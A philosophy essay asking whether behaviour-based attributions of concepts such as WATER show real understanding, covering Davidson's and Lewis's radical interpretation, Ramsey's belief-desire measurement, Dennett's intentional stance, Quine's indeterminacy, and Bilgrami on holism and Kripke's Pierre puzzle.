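# Can attributing concepts from behaviour show that an agent understands them?

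## What attributing a concept means, and what the question asks

In the philosophy of mind, attributing a concept to someone means crediting them with a thought that contains it, usually to explain or predict what they do. People constantly do this with one another, and also with animals and machines. Philosophers disagree about what these attributions can show. Some hold that if the best account of an agent's behaviour credits it with the concept of water, the agent has that concept and there is nothing more to find out. Others treat the behaviour as evidence, and think that having the concept depends on something else, such as a language or the right internal mechanisms.

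### One action at a tap

A woman holds a glass under the kitchen tap and turns the handle. The ordinary explanation is that she wanted water and believed that the tap would supply it. Both parts are needed, because she would not have turned the handle if she had thought the pipes were dry or had not wanted water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the general pattern: someone who wants an outcome, believes that a certain action would bring it about and has no stronger conflicting desire will typically form the intention to act. The same pattern also lets us predict behaviour. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has heard that she will be at this evening's party, so anyone who knows both facts will expect Jay to stay away.

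The woman's desire and her belief both concern water, so they have a part in common. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, described how we ordinarily treat beliefs as complex states whose components can recur in other beliefs and in desires. His example was the concept of water, which figures in the belief that water is H2O, the belief that Lake Michigan holds mostly water, and the desire for a glass of water. A concept, in this sense, is a component of a thought, and philosophers often write its name in capitals, as WATER. The woman's desire and belief explain her action only because they share this component. A desire for water and a belief about where to find gravel would give her no reason to turn the handle. So anyone who explains the action in the ordinary way has already credited her with WATER, perhaps without noticing.

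The American philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis separated raw behaviour, such as fingers moving along certain paths, from behaviour under a description that already includes a purpose, such as signing a cheque. "Filling a glass because she is thirsty" is a description of the second kind. A camera would record only a hand, a handle and a rising level of liquid, and she might instead be about to water a plant or checking a repair. Behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, and a change in one can offset a change in another, so no single movement determines what she believes or wants.

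Most of these rival explanations still mention water, so they are less of a problem for the claim that she has the concept. The more troublesome ones keep her purpose the same but change how she thinks of what is in the glass. For example, she may have thought of it only as something cold to drink.

### Why the wording matters

We normally state what someone believes with a "that" clause, as in "she believes *that the tap will supply water*". The clause gives the content of the belief. Different attitudes can share a content, since one person may hope and another doubt that the tap will supply water. Attitudes with content are also about something, a property philosophers call intentionality. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word has its root in the Latin *tendere*,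 which suggests a mind aiming at a target, and has little to do with doing things on purpose. The woman's belief about the tap has intentionality even though she never set out to acquire it. The target also need not exist. For example, people can admire Sherlock Holmes, and a thirsty person can look for water in a house that has none.

The choice of words inside the "that" clause can affect whether a belief report seems true. The usual example is Lois Lane, who admires Superman and works beside Clark Kent without knowing that they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true. "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, although it only swaps one name for another name of the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains why. We generally assume that a person who sincerely accepts a sentence she understands believes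 what it expresses. Lois accepts both "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If the two names were interchangeable in belief reports, we would have to say that she believes a proposition and its negation, and is therefore irrational. But Lois is not irrational, because she doesn't know that the two names refer to the same man.

The German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892, concluded that names in a belief report stand for ways of thinking of a thing, whereas elsewhere they stand for the thing itself. His solution is still disputed. Saul Kripke, for example, blamed our practice of reporting beliefs. An everyday case of the phenomenon is a small child filling a glass with water. Water is H2O, but she may have no belief that involves the concept of H2O, and an explanation that credits her with one would then misdescribe her thought, even though it identifies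 the liquid correctly.

Reports of belief do not always follow the believer's way of thinking, though. Someone can point at Clark Kent and truly say that Lois believes *he* is strong, without suggesting that Lois would put it that way. A report can be true, and can help us predict what an agent will do, while some of its words reflect only the speaker's way of thinking. We therefore can't simply read an agent's concepts off the attributions we find useful. To credit the woman with WATER, we need a true report in which the word "water" captures how she herself thinks of what is in the glass.

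Stich's analysis of what a speaker does in making an attribution reveals the same risk. If I say "She believes that the tap will supply water", I mean roughly that she is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would typically lie behind my own sincere utterance of "the tap will supply water". The speaker is comparing her state with a possible state of their own. How close the match must be is a further question, which is hard to answer if, as holism holds, what a belief is depends on its connections with many others. Stich meant the analysis to describe ordinary thinking and left open whether anything in people's heads corresponds to it.

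People also disagree about what kind of thing the speaker credits her with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists the main options. Most cognitive scientists take a concept to be a mental representation, something like a word in an inner language. Philosophers such as Michael Dummett take it to be an ability, so having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. Followers of Frege take it to be an abstract meaning that a thinker grasps. All of these views are compatible with calling concepts components of thoughts, but the choice between them affects what evidence one would look for. If a concept is an ability, it should eventually show in an agent's performance, but if it is a representation, an agent could in principle perform perfectly well without it.

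### Three things "understands the concept" can mean

In the weakest sense, understanding a concept means having it, or being able to think thoughts that involve it. This can take little knowledge. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes a concept from a *conception*, the body of information that a thinker uses to sort things and make inferences about them. A plumber and a toddler may both have the concept WATER even though their conceptions of it barely overlap. Many philosophers would accept that a thinker can have a concept and still be badly wrong about what it applies to. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, reports a view on which people have the concept of water because they deal with H2O in certain ways and defer to experts about what counts as water. If that view is correct, much of what gives the woman her concept is outside her head.

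Often "understands" has a more demanding meaning, which teachers use: the person grasps the concept well. Shea's example, from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, is division. Children grasp division properly when they acquire a small group of linked ideas, chiefly that dividing a quantity repeatedly makes it smaller but never reduces it to zero. A child who shares out twelve sweets correctly but expects repeated halving to end in nothing can use division to some extent but doesn't grasp it fully. Good grasp comes in degrees, whereas people usually talk of having a concept as all or nothing.

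Understanding can also mean the feeling of something falling into place. This feeling and a good grasp can each occur without the other. People sometimes feel that they have understood a proof when they have not, and they can follow a familiar recipe competently with no feeling of insight. It is more contentious whether an agent can have a concept without any felt experience. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, 2021) mentions philosophers who hold that the contents of thoughts depend at least partly on what it is like to have experiences or to think. On their view, a being with no experience might have no concepts. Most of the dispute about attribution concerns having a concept in the weakest sense. The dispute gets confused when one side argues that an agent has the concept and the other replies that the agent grasps it badly or feels nothing.

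### Two readings of "ground"

The title question is whether an agent's behaviour, and the attributions that explain it, can ground the claim that the agent has a concept. "Ground" is ambiguous. On the evidential reading, behaviour is a sign that the agent has the concept, as a fever is a sign of infection, but having the concept consists in something else. On the constitutive reading, having the concept consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, and the interpretation does not have to match any further condition. Philosophers call views that accept the constitutive reading interpretivism. In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) states the view for belief, saying that to believe is "to be aptly interpretable as believing".

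In setting up the case of Karl, Lewis distinguished what determines the facts about Karl's mind from how anyone could find them out. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?", meaning how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. The story includes an interpreter to dramatise this question. Lewis's physical facts also include Karl's inner parts and his history, so one can hold that interpretation settles what someone thinks without holding that outward behaviour does.

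Mölder, who defends interpretivism, holds in *Belief* that people have the mental states that *canonical* attributions would credit them with, whether or not anyone makes those attributions. An attribution is canonical if it fits the information about a person's behaviour, circumstances and background together coherently, and would need no revision if someone made it. The constitutive reading should therefore not be taken to mean that calling someone a believer makes them one. Mölder rejects that idea because an act of attribution may be whimsical and ignore the evidence.

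The two readings do not quite cover all the options. Byrne (1998), in *Interpretivism*, considers the thesis that someone believes a thing if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to say so, and that we can know this without investigation. Byrne calls this thesis "interpretivism" but denies that it tells us what belief consists in. An "if and only if" claim does not establish which side explains the other. The interpreter also has beliefs, so the thesis assumes the kind of fact that a constitutive account should explain. One could therefore accept that ideal interpretation is never wrong without holding that belief consists in interpretation.

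A science-fiction case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief shows how the readings can lead to different answers. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His behaviour and his dispositions to behave are entirely normal, and nobody knows what is inside him. On the evidential reading, his career is very good evidence that he has the concept of a tax return, and it would satisfy most people. But if having a concept requires a certain inner structure, a look inside his head could still show that he lacks the concept. On the constitutive reading, if correct interpretation depends only on how he acts and would act, he has the concept. Looking inside his head could change that conclusion only by revealing that he would act differently from how everyone had supposed.

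The answer to the title question can be "no" if attributions are evidence that an agent has a concept, because they can make it reasonable, even overwhelmingly reasonable, to think so but cannot guarantee it. It can be "yes" if having the concept consists in its being correctly attributable to the agent, because a correct attribution then guarantees it. Even then, the onlooker at the tap has to know whether the attribution is correct, and one filled glass is little evidence of that. The answer also depends on the sense of "understands". The constitutive reading has some plausibility for having a concept, and perhaps for grasping it well. It is far less plausible for felt experience, since a feeling does not seem like something that could consist in how best to explain someone's movements.

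Philosophers have given three main answers. Interpretivists, the best known being Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that correct interpretation settles whether an agent has a concept. They usually add a rule of charity, under which the interpreter should find the agent largely consistent and largely right about its surroundings. Akeel Bilgrami, who draws on Davidson, adds that only the part of an agent's conception that is relevant in a given context explains its action there. A second answer is that concepts require language. Davidson also holds this view, because on his account a believer is a being whose behaviour an interpreter could make sense of as speech. The third answer, given by representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is that the agent's inner workings must be of the right kind, however it behaves. The three camps disagree about how coherent an agent must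 be to have any concepts, whether one can have a concept that one misunderstands, and what to make of animals and language models that pass some tests and fail others.

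## The view that correct interpretation settles what an agent thinks

Interpretivists hold that having a concept consists in being correctly interpretable as having it, so they must explain what makes an interpretation correct. They can't say that a correct interpretation matches the agent's thoughts, because they are trying to explain what it is to have those thoughts. Instead, they describe an interpreter who starts with no knowledge of what a person believes, wants or means, and they set out rules for working these out. Philosophers call this radical interpretation. Roughly, an interpretation is correct if, given all the evidence, no rival fits the rules better.

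Davidson published "Radical Interpretation" in 1973 and "Thought and Talk" in 1975, and Lewis's paper about Karl came out between them. Dennett arrived at a related view from a different direction, by asking how people predict what a chess computer or a neighbour will do.

### From a sound to a belief

Davidson borrowed the setting from his teacher, W. V. Quine. A linguist is among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "Gavagai!" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes what Davidson's interpreter would do next. She notes that the speaker held this sentence true at noon on Saturday, with a rabbit in view. After enough similar observations, she concludes that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. She takes this as support for a claim about meaning, that "Gavagai!"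 is true, when someone says it, if and only if that person can see a rabbit at the time.

Davidson deliberately gives the interpreter little evidence. One can often tell that a person holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. But holding a sentence true is a state of mind, and Byrne argues that Davidson should have started with only sounds and bodily movements.

The interpreter's observations also don't settle what the speakers mean, because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Perhaps "Gavagai!" means that a hare is present, and these people mistake every rabbit for a hare. The interpreter can use charity to infer the meaning, by assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in the same position. This assumption applies most strongly to sentences about things in plain view. For sentences further from observation, she can more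 readily conclude that the speaker is mistaken, and she should do so when the speaker's history makes a mistake more likely than agreement.

Davidson thought that interpreters have to be charitable because without a good deal of consistency there would be nothing to interpret. Suppose an interpreter decided that "Gavagai!" expressed a belief about rabbits, although people mostly said it when no rabbit was near and drew conclusions from it that had nothing to do with rabbits. She would have no grounds for connecting the belief with rabbits. How much inconsistency an interpreter can allow is a separate question, discussed later.

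A single sentence is weak evidence for a theory of interpretation, so the interpreter has to test her theory as a whole. For example, a theory of German might entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Because snow is white and grass is green, the theory gets the truth of that sentence right. But it goes wrong elsewhere, because German speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee", and "Schnee" should make the same contribution to both sentences. Interpretation is therefore holistic, in that how the interpreter understands one sentence depends on how she understands many others.

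The same method helps with the woman at the tap. If she thought of the liquid only as something cold to drink, lemonade would do just as well, and she would have no reason to fill a bucket from the tap to wash the floor. An observer who follows her for a day can rule out explanations that someone who only saw her fill one glass could not.

Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing which sentences a speaker holds true, whereas Lewis's has to work out even that from the physical facts about Karl. Lewis also thought that Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech. He preferred that the interpreter first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does, treating talk as one kind of behaviour among others. She then uses those attitudes to find out what his words mean, and only at the end states his beliefs in his own language. If this order is right, the first stage needs no language,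 which matters because Davidson denied that creatures without language have thoughts.

Two rules govern that first stage. The first requires the ascribed beliefs and desires to make sense of Karl's conduct. Judged by those beliefs and desires, what he did at a given moment should have had the highest expected value of all the things he could have done. The second is a more careful version of charity. Karl need not agree with us, but some common way of learning from evidence should lead from our experience to our beliefs and from his experience to his. If everyone around him had always told him that whales were fish, the charitable interpreter would ascribe that mistaken belief to him. Lewis treated desires in a similar way, through shared basic values, and allowed that upbringing changes what people want, such as whether they like raw eel.

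These demands conflict, so the interpreter proceeds by trial and correction. The desire she ascribes to explain Karl's behaviour today may require her to ascribe an odd belief too, and that belief may undermine her explanation of something he said last week. She then changes the desire or the belief and checks the rest again. Lewis didn't require an efficient procedure, since his imaginary interpreter could try every complete solution and keep the ones that fit.

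### Putting numbers on belief and desire

Choices present the same problem of two unknowns. A person who turns down a bet may think it will probably lose, or may not want the prize much. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to separate belief from desire, and his method is the clearest case of an interpreter inferring states of mind from behaviour.

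Suppose a thirsty hiker could get a bottle of cold water (A), nothing (B) or a cup of tea (C). She prefers the water to the tea, and the tea to nothing. Utilities are numbers that represent how much she wants each outcome. They have no natural zero or unit, so the interpreter may set u(A) = 10 and u(B) = 0.

The interpreter next looks for a proposition that the hiker believes to degree one half and doesn't care about for its own sake. Let *e* be the proposition that a certain coin will land heads. The interpreter offers her two gambles. One gives her the water if *e* is true and nothing if it is false, and the other swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would choose the gamble that gives water on heads. Suppose she is indifferent, and let *q* be her degree of belief in *e*. Then

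10*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 0*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

and *q* must be one half. The interpreter has found this out without asking her anything about probability.

The interpreter can now use *e* to measure her desires. A gamble on *e* is worth the midpoint between its two prizes. If she is indifferent between a carton of juice and a gamble that gives water if *e* and nothing otherwise, the juice is worth 5. Anything she values equally with a gamble on *e* between the juice and the water is worth 7.5. By repeatedly halving intervals, the interpreter can place any outcome on the scale as precisely as necessary. Suppose the tea is worth 7.

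Now let *p* be the proposition that the spring above the path is running, and assume that she cares about the spring only for the sake of a drink. The interpreter offers her the tea for certain, or a gamble that gives the water if *p* is true and nothing otherwise. If she is indifferent, and *x* is her degree of belief in *p*, then u(C) = *x*·u(A) + (1 − *x*)·u(B). Rearranging gives

*x* = (u(C) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)) = (7 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.7

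So she believes to degree 0.7 that the spring is running. The interpreter can also use the figures to predict that she will prefer the gamble on the spring, which is worth 7 to her, to the juice, which is worth 5. If she takes the juice, the interpreter has to change a number or reconsider what she thought was on offer.

Davidson knew from experience how delicate this is. At Stanford in the 1950s, he, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried to measure people's utilities along Ramsey's lines. *Davidson: Decision and Interpretation* (Harnay and Rème 2017) describes how the team used a die marked with nonsense syllables, which should have meant nothing to people, but they became attached to particular syllables, for example when the same one came up three times in a row. The experimenters responded by rotating three dice and delaying the payments.

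A deeper problem would remain even if the dice worked perfectly. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the hiker thinks of A, B or *p*. She may think of the bottle's contents as water, as H2O or as whatever the guide is carrying. If the spring above the path is also the source of the village stream, *p* could equally be the proposition that the source of the village stream is flowing. Her choices would be the same in each case, and so would the 7, the 10 and the 0.7. We can therefore use the method to find out how strongly she believes something, but we have to assume what it is that she believes.

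Further choices would exclude some of these descriptions, as the lemonade did at the tap. Others can be told apart only by putting the options into words. A hiker who has never studied chemistry might readily accept an offer of "water" but hesitate over an offer of "H2O". But then, as Davidson asked, "how can the experimenter know what those words mean to the subject?" He had in mind work by the psychologist Ward Edwards, who in 1954 compared bets that differed only in wording. Edwards might offer to pay two dollars on heads and collect one on tails, or state the loss first, to see whether people's preferences changed.

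Davidson concluded that a theory of choice and a theory of meaning depend on each other. His "unified theory" of 1980 started from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which people have preferences about which propositions are true and explicit gambles are unnecessary. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. The interpreter is to work out a person's degrees of belief, desires and meanings together from the pattern of their preferences among these sentences. Davidson thereby conceded that choices among goods, however many the interpreter records, can fix the strength of an attitude without settling which concepts it contains.

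### Could a thought stay hidden from the interpreter?

So far, the procedure might be only a good way of finding out what people think. To show that correct interpretation settles what they think, interpretivists need to argue that an interpreter who had all the evidence could not miss anything about a person's thoughts.

Davidson's argument begins with how people learn to talk. Children learn the meaning of "water" from what others say and do in surroundings they share, since nobody can show them a meaning directly. Whatever they learn must therefore be available in public behaviour, and an interpreter who had observed all of that behaviour could learn it too. The interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, because neither can be worked out without the other. Davidson inferred that a speaker's words have no meaning beyond what a fully informed interpreter could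 discover, and that the same is true of the speaker's beliefs. Byrne observes that this claim would be empty if being "fully informed" included knowing those beliefs.

The argument is better at showing that meanings are public than at showing that thoughts are. Even if a child can learn from me only what I make public, I could still have thoughts that I keep to myself and would never act on. Taken literally, Davidson's remark even allows for beliefs that no one could learn about, although Byrne thinks the rest of the paper makes clear that Davidson meant to exclude them. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects more generally that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing he says about interpretation supports, though the view may still be true. Ludwig (2017), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, rejects the assumption that behaviour, together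 with what we can know about speakers in advance, is enough to recover a correct theory of what they mean.

Lewis offered an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone learns a language. He held that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from a body of common-sense principles about how people's attitudes relate to what they perceive and do. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to those principles. Suppose someone proposes that Karl has a belief about water that no evidence could affect, that combines with none of his desires and that would never give him a reason to do anything. This state has none of the features that the word "belief" stands for, so anyone who called it a belief would be using the word to mean something else.

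I find this the better argument of the two, but its conclusion is less about behaviour than it seems.

Lewis (1983) holds in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the right interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his whole kind, which for most purposes means human beings. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In calculators of this type, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in the machines generally. If a defect gives the state an unusual role in one calculator, Lewis thought, that calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state. Likewise, Karl might believe himself a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief.

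An observer with a complete record of Karl's own conduct could therefore get him wrong. Lewis's interpreter also knows what goes on inside Karl's head. The more an interpreter knows, the easier it is to accept that nothing could stay hidden from her, but the less the thesis supports attributions based on behaviour alone. Byrne doesn't count Lewis as an interpretivist, because the interpreter is a device that Lewis could drop. But Lewis's statement that the best scheme is "*ipso facto* correct" plainly expresses the constitutive reading.

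### Useful fictions, real patterns and surfaces

Dennett's interpreter aims to predict what an agent will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits (the physical stance) or from the way its program works (the design stance), but a person at the board has no hope of doing either. It is more practical to treat the machine as an opponent that wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger, which Dennett called the intentional stance.

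An instrumentalist would say that the success of the intentional stance shows only that it is useful. On this view, talking about what the computer wants is just a way of calculating what it will do, and the same may be true of people. Byrne finds hints of this position in Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971). If it is right, crediting the woman at the tap with the concept WATER helps us predict what she will do but gives us no evidence about whether she has the concept.

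Dennett came to think that the predictions work because they track something real. In "True Believers" he imagined Martians who know enough physics to predict every movement people make. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can foresee each motion of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But unless they also see the broker as someone who wants to buy shares, they miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. "Real Patterns" (1991) added a test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a piece-by-piece list, even if that description has to allow for a few errors. "She wants some water and thinks the tap works" is a short description of an enormous range of possible movements. On this view, which Dennett called mild realism, beliefs are as real as the patterns are, and they need not correspond one by one to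 separate items in the brain.

The constitutive claim is separate from mild realism, which concerns how real beliefs are. Someone could accept mild realism while holding that a belief is the inner state that produces the pattern. Dennett rejected this view in "True Believers", writing that "all there is to really and truly believing that *p*" is being a system whose best, most predictive interpretation includes the belief that *p*. One can also combine the constitutive claim with a stronger realism than Dennett's. Lewis, for example, thought the best scheme should identify Karl's attitudes with physical states of Karl.

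Schwitzgebel has recently defended a closely related view in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialists hold that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, and that deep facts about brains or cognitive architecture matter only because they produce the surface ones. Schwitzgebel counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. On their views, an object made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like a person who believes this. No such object could exist, but the example shows how little the material matters on these views.

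Schwitzgebel has a broader notion of the surface, which includes conscious experience as well as behaviour. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous, avoid wearing them, feel revolted at the sight of them, think less of the taste of a friend who wears them, and so on. Personality traits work the same way. Something in extraverts' brains presumably makes them outgoing, but being an extravert consists in the outgoing pattern, whatever causes it.

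Schwitzgebel's most persuasive argument concerns why we care about beliefs. In his example, Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as Trina does but has a very different internal architecture, so someone proposes that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what the two friends have in common. That word would be the useful one, and they would apply it to new acquaintances whose architecture they didn't know. Schwitzgebel suspects that "believe" meant this all along, or should have. Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum answer that a scientific account should describe the architecture. Schwitzgebel replies that this would give a science of human belief, or perhaps mammalian belief, and would be no guide to creatures built differently.

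The argument from usefulness shows that we need a word for the shared pattern. It is less clear whether that word covers everything we want from "concept", because we sometimes care how a person reaches an answer as well as which answer they reach. Including experience in the pattern also means that behaviour alone cannot settle whether an entity believes something. On Schwitzgebel's view, an entity with no experience is at best a borderline believer, however well it behaves. He proposes the term "belief\*" for the behavioural part of the pattern, which such an entity could have in full.

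### The thermostat

Critics of Dennett often bring up the thermostat. It turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it is warm. We could predict this by supposing that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is now at 17. If being predictable in this way is all there is to believing, the thermostat is a believer and presumably has the concept of temperature. Most people regard that as a reason to reject the theory.

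Dennett first required that the intentional stance add to what we can already predict. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. The requirement rules out lecterns, but it works less well for thermostats. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, but Dennett's Martians could predict us that way too.

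His better reply concerns what the thermostat's supposed beliefs are about. Dennett pointed out that the same control mechanism, unchanged, could be connected to different devices and regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. So the mechanism offers no basis for crediting the thermostat with TEMPERATURE rather than WATER LEVEL or SPEED, much as Ramsey's numbers offered no basis for choosing between ways of thinking about a drink. If the device gains more ways of detecting and dealing with cold, and learns which rooms people use and what fuel costs, each addition makes it harder to reconnect the device to something else without disrupting its behaviour. Eventually one interpretation of its states stands out, and Dennett thought that the device would then have beliefs in the same sense that people do.

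The other interpretivists require more of a believer. Davidson required a large network of attitudes and a language. On Lewis's version of charity, an agent's beliefs must be those that a sensible way of learning would produce from its history of evidence, and an ordinary thermostat has no history that affects what it does next. Byrne's reading of Dennett suggests another reply. On that reading, the ideal interpreter attributes beliefs as people ordinarily do, but without their lapses, and people say that thermostats have beliefs only as a joke or a shorthand.

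These replies succeed against the objection as it stands, but they change the theory. Predictive success was supposed to be sufficient, but now the successful interpretation must also be rich enough to exclude rivals about quite different subjects. There is no sharp point at which a device's behaviour becomes rich enough for this, so interpretivists have to accept that some things are borderline believers. That seems tolerable, since the same is true of infants on almost any theory. A machine that matched all our behaviour by looking up each response in a vast table would be a harder case, because its behaviour would be as rich as ours.

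### Several interpretations that fit equally well

Quine used the rabbit example to argue that translation is indeterminate. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so "Gavagai!" is true on the same occasions whether the word applies to rabbits or to their parts. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must already know which native word means "same". If she takes that word to mean "belongs to the same animal as", she can keep translating "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and still fit every answer. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. This seems to be a problem for an interpretivist who agrees with him. If correct interpretation settles what people think and no interpretation is uniquely correct, there may be no fact about what they think.

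Davidson accepted much of Quine's reasoning but rejected the conclusion. He compared rival interpretations to scales of temperature. A room has a temperature whether we record it as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, because both scales record the same facts in different ways. On this view, the structure that all the best interpretations share is what is real about meaning.

The hiker's utilities fit Davidson's comparison. Suppose a second interpreter gives the water 23, nothing 3 and the tea 17. Every number is different, but her degree of belief in *p* is (17 − 3) / (23 − 3), which is again 0.7. The change of scale preserves degrees of belief and comparisons between differences in utility, so it would be silly to ask whether the water is really worth 10 or 23.

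The comparison with temperature scales fits concepts less well. A simple rule converts Celsius into Fahrenheit, so two thermometers that use different scales don't contradict each other. But an interpreter who credits a speaker with the concept RABBIT and one who credits the same speaker with UNDETACHED RABBIT PART do seem to disagree about how the speaker thinks. They agree about when whole sentences are true, and if only what they agree on is real, there is no fact about which of the two concepts the speaker has.

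Lewis was more hopeful than Quine, but he largely conceded this point. He thought it hopeless to deny that, without some further constraint, the truth conditions of whole sentences fail to fix the meanings of their parts. He also accepted that there might be no perfect interpretation of a confused person, as perhaps with a compulsive thief's desires, and that several compromises might then be equally good. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ over someone's beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of their sentences. He would take a proof that they could to show only "that we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is hard to see what could count against it. He later suggested an additional constraint, that interpreters should favour contents that pick out natural divisions in the world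 over gerrymandered ones, and so favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. It is disputable whether this constraint is one of the common-sense principles that define belief or was added to get the right answer.

In "Real Patterns", Dennett described two interpreters who find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each treating as noise some of what the other explains. They may make different predictions but do equally well overall. Dennett thought there might then be no deeper fact to show that one of them had found the person's real beliefs.

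Interpretation is still not arbitrary, because most interpretations of the woman at the tap are bad, such as one on which she wants gravel and believes that taps supply it. In his postscripts, Lewis proposed that where the best interpretations conflict, a person's attitudes are indeterminate, and we may take the person to have just the attitudes on which those interpretations agree. An interpreter can then be wrong by denying something that all the best interpretations include, or by insisting on something that only some of them include. On all of them, the woman presumably wants what comes out of the tap and believes that turning the handle will produce it. They may still differ on whether she thinks of it as water or through some other concept that would lead her to say and do the same things.

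## Bilgrami on one kind of content and local explanation

Interpretivists make sense of an agent's words and actions together, and most accept that what a belief is depends on its connections with many others. This seems to be a problem for ordinary explanations. We explain why two people fill a glass at the tap by saying that both believe the tap will supply water. But if a person's concept of water depends on everything they believe about water, the two people probably have different concepts, and so they don't share the belief.

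In *Belief and Meaning* (1992), Akeel Bilgrami, a philosopher at Columbia University, tried to keep both holism and the explanation of action. He defended the unity of content, the thesis that a single kind of content explains what people do. He also argued that only the part of an agent's conception of a thing that is relevant in the context explains a given action, which he called the locality of content.

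### When every belief about water counts

It is hard to set a limit on the connections between beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* traces a chain from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia". In a more personal example from Sztencel's *Meaning and individual minds* (2013), someone whose neighbour keeps a cat may connect cats with that neighbour, the neighbour with ophthalmology, and ophthalmology with hospitals. Few other people make these connections, so if they all contribute to that person's concept CAT, hardly anyone else shares it.

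Concepts would also be unstable. The philosopher Ned Block points out that on some versions of holism, a word changes its meaning whenever its user changes any belief that the word would help to express, and that most philosophers find this extremely implausible. A boy who learns on Tuesday that water expands when it freezes would no longer have the concept of water he had on Monday. He couldn't even reject his old beliefs about water, because they would not contain his new concept.

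Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that holists can't state psychological laws. Sztencel considers the law that believing one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenaline. If everyone's beliefs about danger differ in content, people don't share a single belief that the law could generalise about.

Block replied that psychology can use laws that generalise over contents without specifying them. One such law is that people do what they think will get them what they want, and it could hold even if no two people ever had the same goal. But to apply this law to the woman at the tap, we must say what she wants and believes, and we do so using our own word "water". If her concept differs from ours, we have misdescribed her. Block's laws therefore preserve the general form of explanation by belief and desire, but not the particular explanations people give of one another.

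Another response is to let only some beliefs count towards a concept, such as those that are true by definition. Fodor thinks nobody can say in a principled way which beliefs these are, and Sztencel agrees. Fodor therefore leaves beliefs out altogether. He holds that a concept's content is only what it stands for, so a chemist and a toddler share WATER as long as each has a mental representation that stands for water. This would restore the generalisations. Bilgrami rejects Fodor's view because of what it implies about people who don't know that two of their words stand for the same thing.

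### Pierre's two cities

In 1979 Kripke described a Frenchman called Pierre, who grows up in Paris speaking only French. Pierre hears about a city from his nanny and says "Londres est jolie". Later he settles in an ugly part of London, picks up English there and says "London is not pretty". He does not know that this is the city he heard about as a child.

If the content of a name is just the city it stands for, Pierre believes that London is pretty and also that it isn't. In *Reference and Naturalism* (1998), Bilgrami objects that the rest of Pierre's behaviour shows that he is logically acute. Like Lois Lane, he lacks a fact that careful reasoning alone would not supply. A charitable interpreter should look for a consistent set of beliefs, and she can find one only by treating "London" and "Londres" as expressing different concepts in Pierre's case. He therefore expresses two beliefs even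 when he says the same thing of both, as in "London is magnificent" and "Londres est magnifique".

We have to explain his actions in the same way. Suppose Pierre, sitting in his London flat, wins a holiday in "Londres" and starts to pack a suitcase. We can't explain the packing by saying only that he wants to go to London. We also have to say that he thinks of it as the city in his nanny's stories.

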